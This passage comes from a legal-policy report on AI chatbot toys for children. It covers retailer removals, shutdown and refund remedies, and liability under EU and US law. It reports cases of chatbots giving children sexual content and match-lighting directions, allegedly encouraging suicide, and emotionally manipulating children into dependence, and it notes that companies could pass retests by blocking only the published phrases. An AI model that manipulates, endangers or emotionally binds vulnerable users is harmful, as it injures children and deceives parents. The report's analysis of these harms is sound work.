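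The suspension also covered only one developer. After OpenAI cut off FoloToy, Futurism's *No Kidding* found several other teddy bears on Amazon whose sellers claimed to use ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. When testers heard sexual content from the Alilo bunny a month later, OpenAI had to investigate whether Alilo was using its service. Although a supplier can cut off a customer in minutes, it may not know which customers are making toys.

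After the first tests, both companies promised a review. When PIRG retested the toys in 2026, it found Kumma much improved but concluded that "[w]hatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient." Until that retest, for most of a year, parents had no independent way to tell which company's promise was more reliable.

### How shops removed AI toys

When NBC News asked shops about the Contixo Pixie-Paw cat in November 2026, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Amazon had sold the cat to NBC's testers and was still offering it on 17 November, according to Tangermann. A few days later, Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products PIRG had flagged.

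On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that it required products to comply with the law. By 2 December it was removing most AI toys for children. Fairplay, a child advocacy group that helped lead the campaign, said Amazon was "far along in the process" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*).

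The removed brands included GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo, but also Curio and Miko, according to Giella. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report found that its platform had the most consistent guardrails. Amazon seems to have acted against AI toys as a group rather than judging each one by its test results. That is defensible while no agreed test exists, but it gives a company little reward for building better guardrails than its competitors.

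Brands now need Amazon's approval before they can return. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists the conditions: a brand must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parental consent where required, and let parents control their child's activity and data. Unlike American toy testing, these conditions cover what a toy says. But Amazon has not explained how it decides whether an experience is suitable, how many conversations anyone has to test, or whether a brand needs new approval when its language model changes. Fairplay's Rachel Franz asked Amazon to make the process transparent and to involve experts in child development.

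Amazon's earlier checks are a reason for caution. In *Toy Sellers Alert*, Michelle_Amazon told sellers that from 3 September 2025 every children's toy in Amazon's American and Canadian stores would need yearly testing or a document check by an approved testing organisation. AI toys with poor guardrails were still on sale more than a year later, and they could have passed those checks without anyone talking to them. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements, but it offered Pixie-Paw until a journalist called.

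Age labels are another weak point, because Amazon kept AI companions for adults on sale. A seller could drop the words about small children, keep the picture of the plush rabbit and call it an adult product. The coalition had found many listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age setting of 16 to 18, and Franz said Amazon had already missed a few toys. eBay had not followed Amazon by early December, so a brand that Amazon removed could still sell there.

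California's ban on AI toys will soon take effect, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell them in the state once it does. The FTC could also act at the federal level. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators urged the agency to seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a full trial, against deceptive or unfair marketing of AI toys.

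Removing a listing or ordering a company to stop advertising a toy does not protect a child who already owns it. The coalition had asked the shops to warn existing owners and offer refunds. Amazon's published conditions concern future sales, and it has announced no general refund for AI toys. Even in the EU, a marketplace may have no duty to contact buyers unless the authorities or the manufacturer recall the toy.

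### Refund, repair, shutdown or cut-off

The main remedies differ most in what they do to the toys already at home.

| Remedy | Who can carry it out | Effect on toys at home | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The toy company or a shop | None, unless the family gives up the toy | Many owners never respond |
| Software fix | The toy company | Changes the replies of every toy that connects | Outsiders can't easily see whether it works or lasts |
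| Remote shutdown | The toy company | Ends open-ended conversation in every toy that connects | The child loses a companion |
| Cutting off the model | The model's supplier | Ends conversation until the company finds another model | The next model may be worse |

A refund is fair to the buyer but offers weak protection. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC reported that consumers dealt with only about 6% of the recalled products in their homes. At that rate, a refund offer for 10,000 bears would remove about 600 and leave 9,400 in homes. The rate could be higher for AI toys, because the company often has an email address from the parent's app, or lower, because a child who loves the bear will not want to give it up. The refund might also not cover everything the family paid. The Alilo bunny's chatbot costs $4.99 a month, and the GPSR's refund rule mentions only the price of the product.

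A software fix reaches far more toys than a recall. If the fault lies in the instructions, filters or model, the company can correct it on the server without parents having to do anything. An offline toy misses the correction, but it usually can't reach the model to give a harmful answer either. The GPSR accepts a software update installed by the consumer as a repair, if installing it is easy and safe. For a known fault, such as a phrase that gets past the filter, a software fix is probably the best first step.

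Remote shutdown makes sense when the company can't say what went wrong, or when a fix has already failed once, as Alilo's did. Samsung took a similar step in December 2016, when it sent recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones, whose batteries could catch fire, an update that stopped them from charging. The network operator Verizon at first refused to deliver the update because some customers might have had no other phone for an emergency. That objection hardly applies to a toy bear, which children can still play with when it no longer talks.

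EU authorities appear able to order a shutdown. The Market Surveillance Regulation's list of corrective actions includes destroying a product "or otherwise rendering it inoperable", and a bear that can no longer talk has lost the function that made it dangerous. In the United States, Section 15 lists only repair, replacement and refund, so a shutdown would probably need the company's agreement, although the CPSC might accept it as a repair if the toy kept its other functions.

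Cutting off the model is the least precise of the four options, because the supplier can't correct the toy's instructions or choose its next model. It may also disable a company's safe toys along with the faulty one. It is most useful against a toy company that ignores everyone else. A supplier can enforce its own terms of use immediately, but neither system gives toy authorities a clear power to order it to do so.

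If what a toy says creates a serious hazard, the best response would combine these measures. The company could switch off open-ended conversation the same day, tell parents why, and let them choose between a refund and a repaired toy once someone had tested the repair.

### Who checks that a fix works

The magnetic figures have no repair to check. For a repaired toy, the CPSC's staff review the company's plan and then receive monthly progress reports. The reports suit a recall that counts returned toys, but they would have little value for a talking bear if they recorded only that 10,000 units had received a new filter.

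American car regulators have more experience with this problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and delivered most of the changes over the internet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration treated this as a full recall, with notices to owners. Four months later it opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. A toy regulator would need the same power to reopen a case, but it would have less evidence, because nobody records a toy's bad answers the way police record car crashes.

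To check a fix, testers need to repeat the conversations that failed, but a company can pass that test by blocking the exact phrases in a published report without fixing the general weakness. Testers should also use new wording and longer conversations, and would need about 300 of these without a failure to support a claim that the toy fails in no more than 1% of them. PIRG's retest of Kumma is good evidence of improvement, but a consumer group testing seven toys can't be expected to run that many conversations with each one.

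The tester also needs a toy like those sold in shops, because a company could give a laboratory a bear with stricter settings, by design or by accident. EU authorities are allowed to buy products under a cover identity, which would solve this if they also set up the app as an ordinary family would. They should repeat the test some months later, because a company that tightened a filter can loosen it just as easily, and would have a reason to if parents complained that the bear had become dull.

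In the EU, a notified body that certified the bear could retest it at the manufacturer's expense, and an authority could keep the case open until it had the results. In the United States, the CPSC could require an independent test as part of a recall plan, but only if it accepted that the hazard was within its powers. For now, the most thorough checks come from consumer groups and journalists, who choose which toys to test and can't make a company show them its logs.

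### When a companion toy goes silent

Switching off a toy's voice can itself upset a child. In December 2024, the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, a $799 AI robot for children aged 5 to 10, that it was closing and that the robot would soon stop working. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. The company supplied a letter to help parents explain the loss, and later released software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running on a computer at home.

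Embodied closed for lack of money, and its robot had not been found dangerous, but a safety shutdown would feel much the same to a six-year-old. Dangol and colleagues watched children treat their toys as social beings after only a short time with them, so a child who has talked to a bear every night for a year may well grieve when it stops talking. The videos are weak evidence of how common or lasting such distress is, and no study has followed children after a shutdown.

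Emotional dependence makes the decision harder, because the more a child depends on the toy, the stronger the reason to end the relationship and the more the ending will hurt. A regulator could sensibly treat physical danger and emotional dependence differently. If a toy bear explains how to strike a match, the company should turn off its voice at once, because a child could be burned that evening. If the worry is that a robot discourages children from leaving, the company could first remove those replies and limit daily use, then end open-ended conversation over a few weeks.

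The company also often doesn't need to silence the toy completely. It could replace the language model with a small set of approved lines, so that the bear still says good night and uses the child's name. Unless the danger is urgent, it could tell parents a day ahead, and it could give them a simple explanation to read aloud to the child. The bear should not give the explanation itself, since a toy that says it is going away because it did something wrong might cause the distress that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

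## Compensation under EU product liability law

Switching off a toy's voice protects other children, but it does not pay for treating a child the toy has already harmed. In the EU, the child's family could rely on strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. The family still has to prove that the toy was defective, that the child suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

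The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD). It is clearer about psychological harm than toy safety law is, but its recitals exclude "information", and a toy maker could argue that a spoken reply is only information.

### Which toys the new rules cover

The PLD covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. The purchase date doesn't matter. If an importer supplied a toy bear to a shop in November 2026, the 1985 directive governs it, even if a parent buys it at Christmas.

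The 1985 directive also imposes strict liability, but it mentions neither software nor psychological health. It lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence could defeat a claim over a toy bear whose language model changed a year after it went on sale.

Some older toys may come under the new rules. Under recital 40 of the PLD, a product that undergoes a substantial modification, including through a software update, counts as newly supplied at that moment. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that "any substantial modification or update" could have this effect. That seems too broad, because recital 58 distinguishes ordinary updates from substantial modifications. A new language model that made the bear more dangerous would be much more likely to count as a substantial modification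 than a spelling correction.

Member states must write the PLD into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

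If a country is late in putting the PLD into national law, a family there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the PLD as far as the wording allows, and the family might be able to claim against the state for the delay. A child in Spain could therefore temporarily have a weaker claim than a child in Germany hurt by an identical toy bear.

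### How the rules apply to a talking toy

The bear is a product, and so is software, whether it runs inside the toy or on a remote server. A language model might also count as a "related service", a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking. Whether the model counts as software or as a related service, it is a component of the bear if the toy maker agreed to the connection. Merely leaving a connection technically possible does not count as agreement, but Kumma's maker did much more than that by offering the toy's owners a choice of models on a web page.

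Damage covers personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under recital 21, a medical professional must have certified the harm, and it must affect the person's general health and be capable of requiring treatment. An anxiety disorder could qualify, but a few nightmares would not. This changes little in Germany, where, according to the government's bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*), the Federal Court of Justice already treats recognised psychological harm as an injury to health.

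The PLD does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy, so parents could not use it to recover the cost of a subscription that a robot had persuaded their child to want.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, the needs of the intended users and how those users will foreseeably behave. Recital 31 specifically mentions children's behaviour and states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning on the box that the AI can make mistakes would therefore do little to protect the maker of a toy bear for three-year-olds from liability.

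Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular reply. But, as under the GPSR, a family could not win just by showing that a competitor's toy has better guardrails.

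Under the PLD, a manufacturer can still argue that a defect arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company keeps control for as long as it can update a toy bear's software. It would probably be liable for a defect even if its supplier had replaced the AI model without telling it, because it had agreed to use that supplier.

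A manufacturer may still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. This defence looks weak for AI toys because researchers and consumer groups have published so many examples of guardrail failures. Finland does not allow the defence.

### What the family can get from the company

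A family will rarely know why a toy bear said something, and may be unable to prove that it said it. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the family has shown that its claim is plausible. This evidence could include conversation logs, the model's instructions and earlier test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the toy was defective.

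However, a company that never kept a conversation, or deleted it promptly to protect the child's privacy, has not refused to hand it over. Recital 46 partly closes this gap by extending the presumption of a defect to products that lack legally required logging functions. That could help with AI toys that count as high-risk under the AI Act once the Act's high-risk rules apply to them in August 2028.

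Other presumptions do not depend on disclosure:

- The court presumes a defect if the toy broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the child suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the toy was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

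The company can try to rebut each of these. For the last one, recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says that the claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, which would make the presumption easier to use. The PLD generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so a court may have to decide whether they can leave the word out.

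### Whether a toy's reply is only information

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

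The Court was interpreting the 1985 directive, which covers movable goods but not services. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* (Mantrov, 2023) explains that the Court regarded the advice as a service "unrelated to the printed newspaper". The advice also could not become part of the newspaper, because a defect depends on characteristics inherent in the product, according to the barristers' note *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2TG, 2021).

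The PLD keeps this limit. Recital 13 states that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of digital files, such as e-books.

A toy maker could argue that a talking bear's reply is only content. Like the reader in *Krone*, a child who is hurt striking a match after the bear explains how is harmed by following advice. If a children's book printed the same directions, the publisher would not be strictly liable for them, and it may seem arbitrary to treat spoken directions differently. On this view, the bear itself is not defective and only conveys bad advice.

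The family would answer that the reply is the behaviour of a product. A person wrote the horseradish column, but software produced the bear's reply on the spot, and under recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". The newspaper would have been the same kind of object without the column, but conversation is the bear's main function and its guardrails are part of its design, so a weakness in them looks like an inherent characteristic in the sense of *Krone*.

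Other parts of the PLD support the family, though not conclusively. Recital 17 treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, even though traffic data is information. Recital 33 deals with smoke alarms, which protect people only by warning them. But a smoke alarm gives a fixed signal, and the German bill's example of faulty traffic data involves a self-driving car that acts on the data without a person deciding whether to follow it.

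The company's best reply is that the family's argument would make the exclusion meaningless, because almost any harmful text from a chatbot could then count as a software defect. But the exclusion would still cover e-books, films and recorded stories, the sort of content recital 13 mentions. It might even cover a scripted toy that played a dangerous line exactly as its writer intended. That would be awkward, since scripted toys are much easier to test than chatbots, but it follows from a rule that separates what people write from what software does.

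Commentators have not settled the matter. The case note *Product Liability for Information products?*, in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the outcome of *Krone* but not all of the arguments for it. KI-Codex, a blog without a named author, applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a wrong answer remains information but can be evidence of a defect in the software that produced it. A blog carries no legal authority, but this is probably the most promising way to present a claim. The family would ask the court to find the guardrails defective, and would use the bear's words as evidence.

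The behaviour reading seems better for AI toys because it gives effect to the PLD's provisions on learning and unexpected behaviour. If replies never counted, those provisions would have little effect on a product that acts only by talking. Also, the exclusion of information appears in a recital, while the articles define software as a product without that exception. Still, a national court could easily see *Krone* as the closest precedent and ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide. The Court took almost 17 months to do so in *Krone*.

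### A burn after dangerous advice

Suppose an importer in Germany brings the Shenzhen bear into the EU in March 2027. That autumn a six-year-old asks the bear how to light a match, follows its directions, and burns a hand and the living-room carpet.

The damage is easy to establish. The burn is a personal injury, for which German law allows compensation for pain and suffering as well as the cost of treatment. Compensation also covers the full damage to the carpet, because the new rules drop the old €500 deduction for property damage. It does not cover the price of the bear, since the PLD excludes damage to the defective product itself.

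To prove a defect, the family could argue that parents are entitled to expect a toy for small children not to teach them to light matches. A court would presume a defect if the toy broke the general safety requirement of the Toy Safety Directive, but the family would first have to prove the breach, which takes much the same evidence as proving the defect directly. The presumption is most useful if an authority has already acted against the bear.

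The child's own bear may never repeat its answer, so the family would want to test others of the same model. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case about pacemakers in which the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a device as defective because its product group had an abnormally high failure rate. Recital 30 of the PLD adopts a similar idea for products from the same series. If ten other bears readily explained how to light a match, the family would have good evidence about their child's bear.

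Proof of causation depends mostly on the log. A recording of the directions, made minutes before the fire, would be strong evidence. Without one, the court would have to rely on the child's account, the tests of other bears and perhaps the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

The company would probably blame the parents for leaving matches within reach. Under Article 13, a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce what the company owes the injured person. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone "for whom the injured person is responsible", can reduce it. A six-year-old is not responsible for a parent, so on a literal reading the child should receive full compensation. The company might then try to recover some of the compensation from the parents under national law, which could leave the family little better off.

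The family would probably win if it had a log of the conversation and the court accepted that the reply was the bear's behaviour. The second condition is the weak point in its case, because a child who follows bad advice resembles the reader in *Krone* who followed the newspaper's advice about horseradish. If the court followed *Krone*, the family could still sue under ordinary German liability law, but it would have to prove that the company was at fault. Published tests showing that the same bear gave dangerous advice would help a great deal, since the company could hardly claim that it had no reason to check.

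### An anxiety disorder after months of conversation

Suppose a seven-year-old talks to the same bear every night for eight months. The bear often says it is frightened when left alone and begs the child to stay. The child stops sleeping elsewhere, then refuses to go to school, and a psychiatrist diagnoses separation anxiety disorder.

The diagnosis should satisfy the PLD's definition of damage. *Krone* is also less of an obstacle here than in the burn case, because the complaint is about how the product behaved over eight months. The bear gave no advice and perhaps said nothing false, so its pleading is hard to compare with a misprint in a health column.

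The family would find it harder to show that the bear was defective. Many parents would accept a toy that says it will miss their child, and there may be no single shocking remark to point to. The family would need logs of the whole period, and ideally the company's instructions to the model. An instruction to keep children talking as long as possible would be strong evidence. The presumption of defectiveness for breaches of safety law may not help, because the breached rule must be intended to prevent this kind of damage, and it is doubtful that the Toy Safety Directive protects mental health. The AI Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities might be a better basis if the bear had materially distorted the child's behaviour.

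Causation is the hardest part to prove. Children develop anxiety disorders for many reasons, including bullying, illness and their parents' separation. An anxious child may also turn to a toy for comfort, so the months of conversation could be a result of the disorder rather than its cause. The ordinary presumption of causation relies primarily on similar cases, and there do not seem to be any yet.

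The family might use the presumption for complex cases, but it would still have to show that the bear was a likely cause. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus, according to Mondaq. Here, such evidence might be that the child had no earlier symptoms, developed fears that closely matched the bear's remarks, and improved after the parents took the bear away. Similar diagnoses among other owners would strengthen the claim.

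The company could also ask for evidence. If it showed that it needed the child's medical or school records, a court might order the family to disclose them, within the limits of national law. Some parents would prefer to drop the case rather than disclose these records.

On current evidence, this family would probably lose, even though the PLD clearly covers the child's illness. Better research could change that, and the family would have some time to wait. They would normally have to sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the toy reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

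### Who the family could sue

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | Main difficulty for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | If the toy was defective, including because of a component it agreed to | It may be in China, where enforcing an EU judgment is hard |
| Importer or the maker's authorised representative | If the maker is outside the EU | It may be a small company with little money |
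| Fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods for others | If the EU has no importer or authorised representative for the toy | The family must show that neither exists |
| Model supplier | If its model was defective and made the toy defective | It can blame the toy maker's design or instructions |
| Shop | If it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | Giving a name ends its liability |
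| Online marketplace | As for a shop, but only if an average buyer would think the marketplace or a trader under its control supplied the toy | Many listings name another seller |

The importer is usually the most practical company to sue, because it is inside the EU and the family doesn't have to prove that it made a mistake. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

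A marketplace such as Amazon could also be liable as a fulfilment company if it stored and shipped the bear for a Chinese seller and the bear had no importer or authorised representative in the EU. A marketplace that only displayed the listing would be much harder to sue.

The model supplier is likely to have the most money and a good defence. Recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, which clearly improves on toy safety law for families. But a general-purpose model that tells an adult how to light a match isn't obviously defective. The supplier could argue that the defect came from putting that model into a toy for small children without adequate filters. Under Article 11, a component maker isn't liable if the design of the finished product caused the defect. A claim would be stronger if the supplier had promoted the model for children's products, or if an update had weakened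 safeguards that the toy maker reasonably relied on.

The supplier could not defeat the claim by citing terms of use that limit its liability, because a contract can't limit an injured person's rights under the PLD. If the toy maker had used a free, open-source model from developers who supplied it outside any commercial activity, the toy maker, not those developers, would be liable for the model's defects.

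A family that wins its case might still not get paid. The PLD doesn't require toy companies to carry insurance, and one claim for a serious burn could bankrupt an importer that sold a few thousand bears. Member states may set up compensation schemes for these victims, but the PLD doesn't require them to.

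## Compensation and free speech in US courts

A family in the United States would sue under the law of its own state, because Congress has never passed a general law like the PLD. State laws on defective products are broadly similar, but some differences could decide a case about a talking toy. The toy maker would also rely on the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. A court order to pay compensation for words can violate it, as a ban can.

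### Design defect, failure to warn and negligence

Suppose the six-year-old lives in California and burned a hand after the Shenzhen bear explained how to light a match. The parents could claim a design defect, meaning that the bear's design made it unreasonably dangerous even if the factory built it as planned. Liability for design defects is strict, as it is under the PLD.

California courts accept either of two tests for a design defect. Under the first, the design is defective if the bear was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. The second weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one, and the company has to justify the design once the family shows that the design caused the injury. Many other states require the family to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The contrast between Curio's Grok and Kumma in PIRG's 2025 tests would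 help the family show this.

The parents could also claim that the company failed to warn them of a danger it knew or should have known about. They would have to show that a proper warning would have changed what they did. A line on the box saying that AI can make mistakes would probably not count as a warning that the bear might teach a child to light matches.

To prove negligence, the family would have to show that the company owed the child a duty of care and did not take reasonable care. A company that never tested the bear at its youngest age setting would have trouble defending itself. Lawyers tend to plead all three claims, since one may survive when another fails. For example, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint about ChatGPT, lists them separately.

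### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical charts

A toy maker could accept that a talking bear is a product but deny that its words are products too. American courts have long made the same distinction between a physical book and its contents.

In 1988 two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims. It reasoned that a book's ideas are not a product, even though its paper and print may be, and that strict liability for ideas could deter people from sharing them.

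The readers proposed a narrower rule that would cover only books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought no court could reliably decide which books those were. The negligence claim failed because publishers have no duty to check the facts in their books. The court also refused to require a warning, since a publisher would have to check the facts to know what to warn about.

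Courts had treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a chart left out the highest ground around a landing site, and a California appeals court held that the chart was a product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court held a chart publisher liable even though the error came from the government's landing procedure.

Sneed accepted these decisions because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. A compass that points the wrong way can lead a walker over a cliff, so it can be defective even if it doesn't directly injure the person holding it. Sneed said software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. He compared the mushroom guide instead to a book about how to use a compass.

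### Which of them a talking toy resembles

An AI toy resembles both in part. A talking bear's stories and jokes are as expressive as those in a children's book, and its directions for striking a match could have come from a camping manual. But the bear is also a device that generates each answer on the spot for one user. If its maker designed guardrails to block such directions and they failed, the software did not produce the result it was designed for.

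The comparison with charts has a weakness. The charts were dangerous because they were wrong, but the bear's directions for lighting a match may be accurate. The family's complaint would be that the bear gave them to a six-year-old, and deciding that complaint requires a judgement about what children should hear. A false answer about a poisonous berry would be an error like the charts', but its subject is almost the same as the mushroom guide's.

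The reasons behind *Winter* fit toys less well than its rule does. Putnam had only distributed someone else's book, but a toy maker chooses the model, writes its instructions and can test the result. Holding the maker liable for a bear's defective guardrails would not deter authors from writing, although it might lead the company to make the bear less interesting. Sneed also noted an earlier case in which a magazine was liable for a defective product because it had given the product its seal of approval. A maker that advertises "safe roleplay", as Pixie-Paw's maker did, has made a similar promise.

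A court should therefore treat a failed guardrail more like a faulty compass than like a bad book. It would have less reason to treat a story that way just because it is sadder or stranger than a parent would like. *Winter* was a federal court's reading of California law, so it does not bind state courts, but judges across the country still cite it, much as European lawyers cite *Krone*.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

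Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The company's Character.AI app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the app's effects on Sewell described below are allegations.

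Garcia alleged that her son began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up, and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in sexual role-play with him. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and paid for a subscription. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later. His last messages were to a character he loved. He said he could come home to her right away, and the chatbot encouraged him.

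Judge Anne Conway separated the app's design from its content to decide whether it was a product. Garcia had complained about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also complained about the design, saying that the app did not check ages or let users exclude indecent material, and that its chatbots imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

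Conway relied partly on a Florida case about Lyft, in which a driver allegedly distracted by the company's app hit someone. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not the information it displayed. That reasoning is easier to apply to a distracting screen than to a chatbot, whose design matters mostly because it affects what the chatbot says. For this reason, Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between the app's defects and its ideas illusory. Still, an app can have defects that don't depend on what the chatbot says, such as the lack of an age check.

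Conway let the negligence claim proceed because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She also allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son, Sewell, off the app if she had known the danger. But Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually expect offensive physical contact for such a claim, and any wrongful conduct was directed at Sewell when Garcia was not present.

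Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, that requires either that the component was defective or that its maker substantially participated in building it into a product, which made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had developed the underlying model and supplied computing power suited to Character.AI's needs. Goldman fears that the ruling could make any supplier of a language model strictly liable for other companies' products. That seems too pessimistic, because a supplier that knows a toy maker only by an email address and a credit card participates far less than Google allegedly did. The supplier could still be liable if its model was defective.

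### What the court decided about speech

The companies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why a language model's words express anything. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 case about social media, that decisions a company leaves to AI may not reflect a human choice to express a message.

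The judge declined to decide at this early stage whether chatbots have constitutional protection, which left the question open. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, called for a higher court to review the decision. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains.

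No appeals court ruled on the question, so other judges are free to disagree with Conway's order. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused a death.

### Chatbot cases since *Garcia*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court is known to have decided which account is right. The terms-of-use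 argument would help a toy maker less, because a company that sells to six-year-olds should expect them to ignore the rules.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026), but coordinating the cases did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Plaintiffs filed four more private suits in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing plaintiffs.

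Federal courts have similar cases. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. He did so because related state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling therefore does not indicate whether the family should win. In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

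State governments are using a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Texas sued under its consumer protection laws on 23 October. A state could sue a toy maker in the same way over safety claims on the toy's box, without having to prove that a spoken reply is a product.

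As of early December 2026, no known American lawsuit has sought compensation from an AI toy maker for harm caused by what its toy said. Parents sued over Hello Barbie in 2015, but they complained about recordings of children's voices. The chatbot cases are the closest guide, though they mostly involve teenagers and adults who typed to an app for months rather than small children talking to a toy.

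### The free speech objection

If a jury orders a company to pay damages because its toy bear explained how to strike a match, the verdict in effect restricts what such toys may say. Character Technologies made this point in its motion to dismiss. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently rejected claims over harmful speech, even when a minor died.

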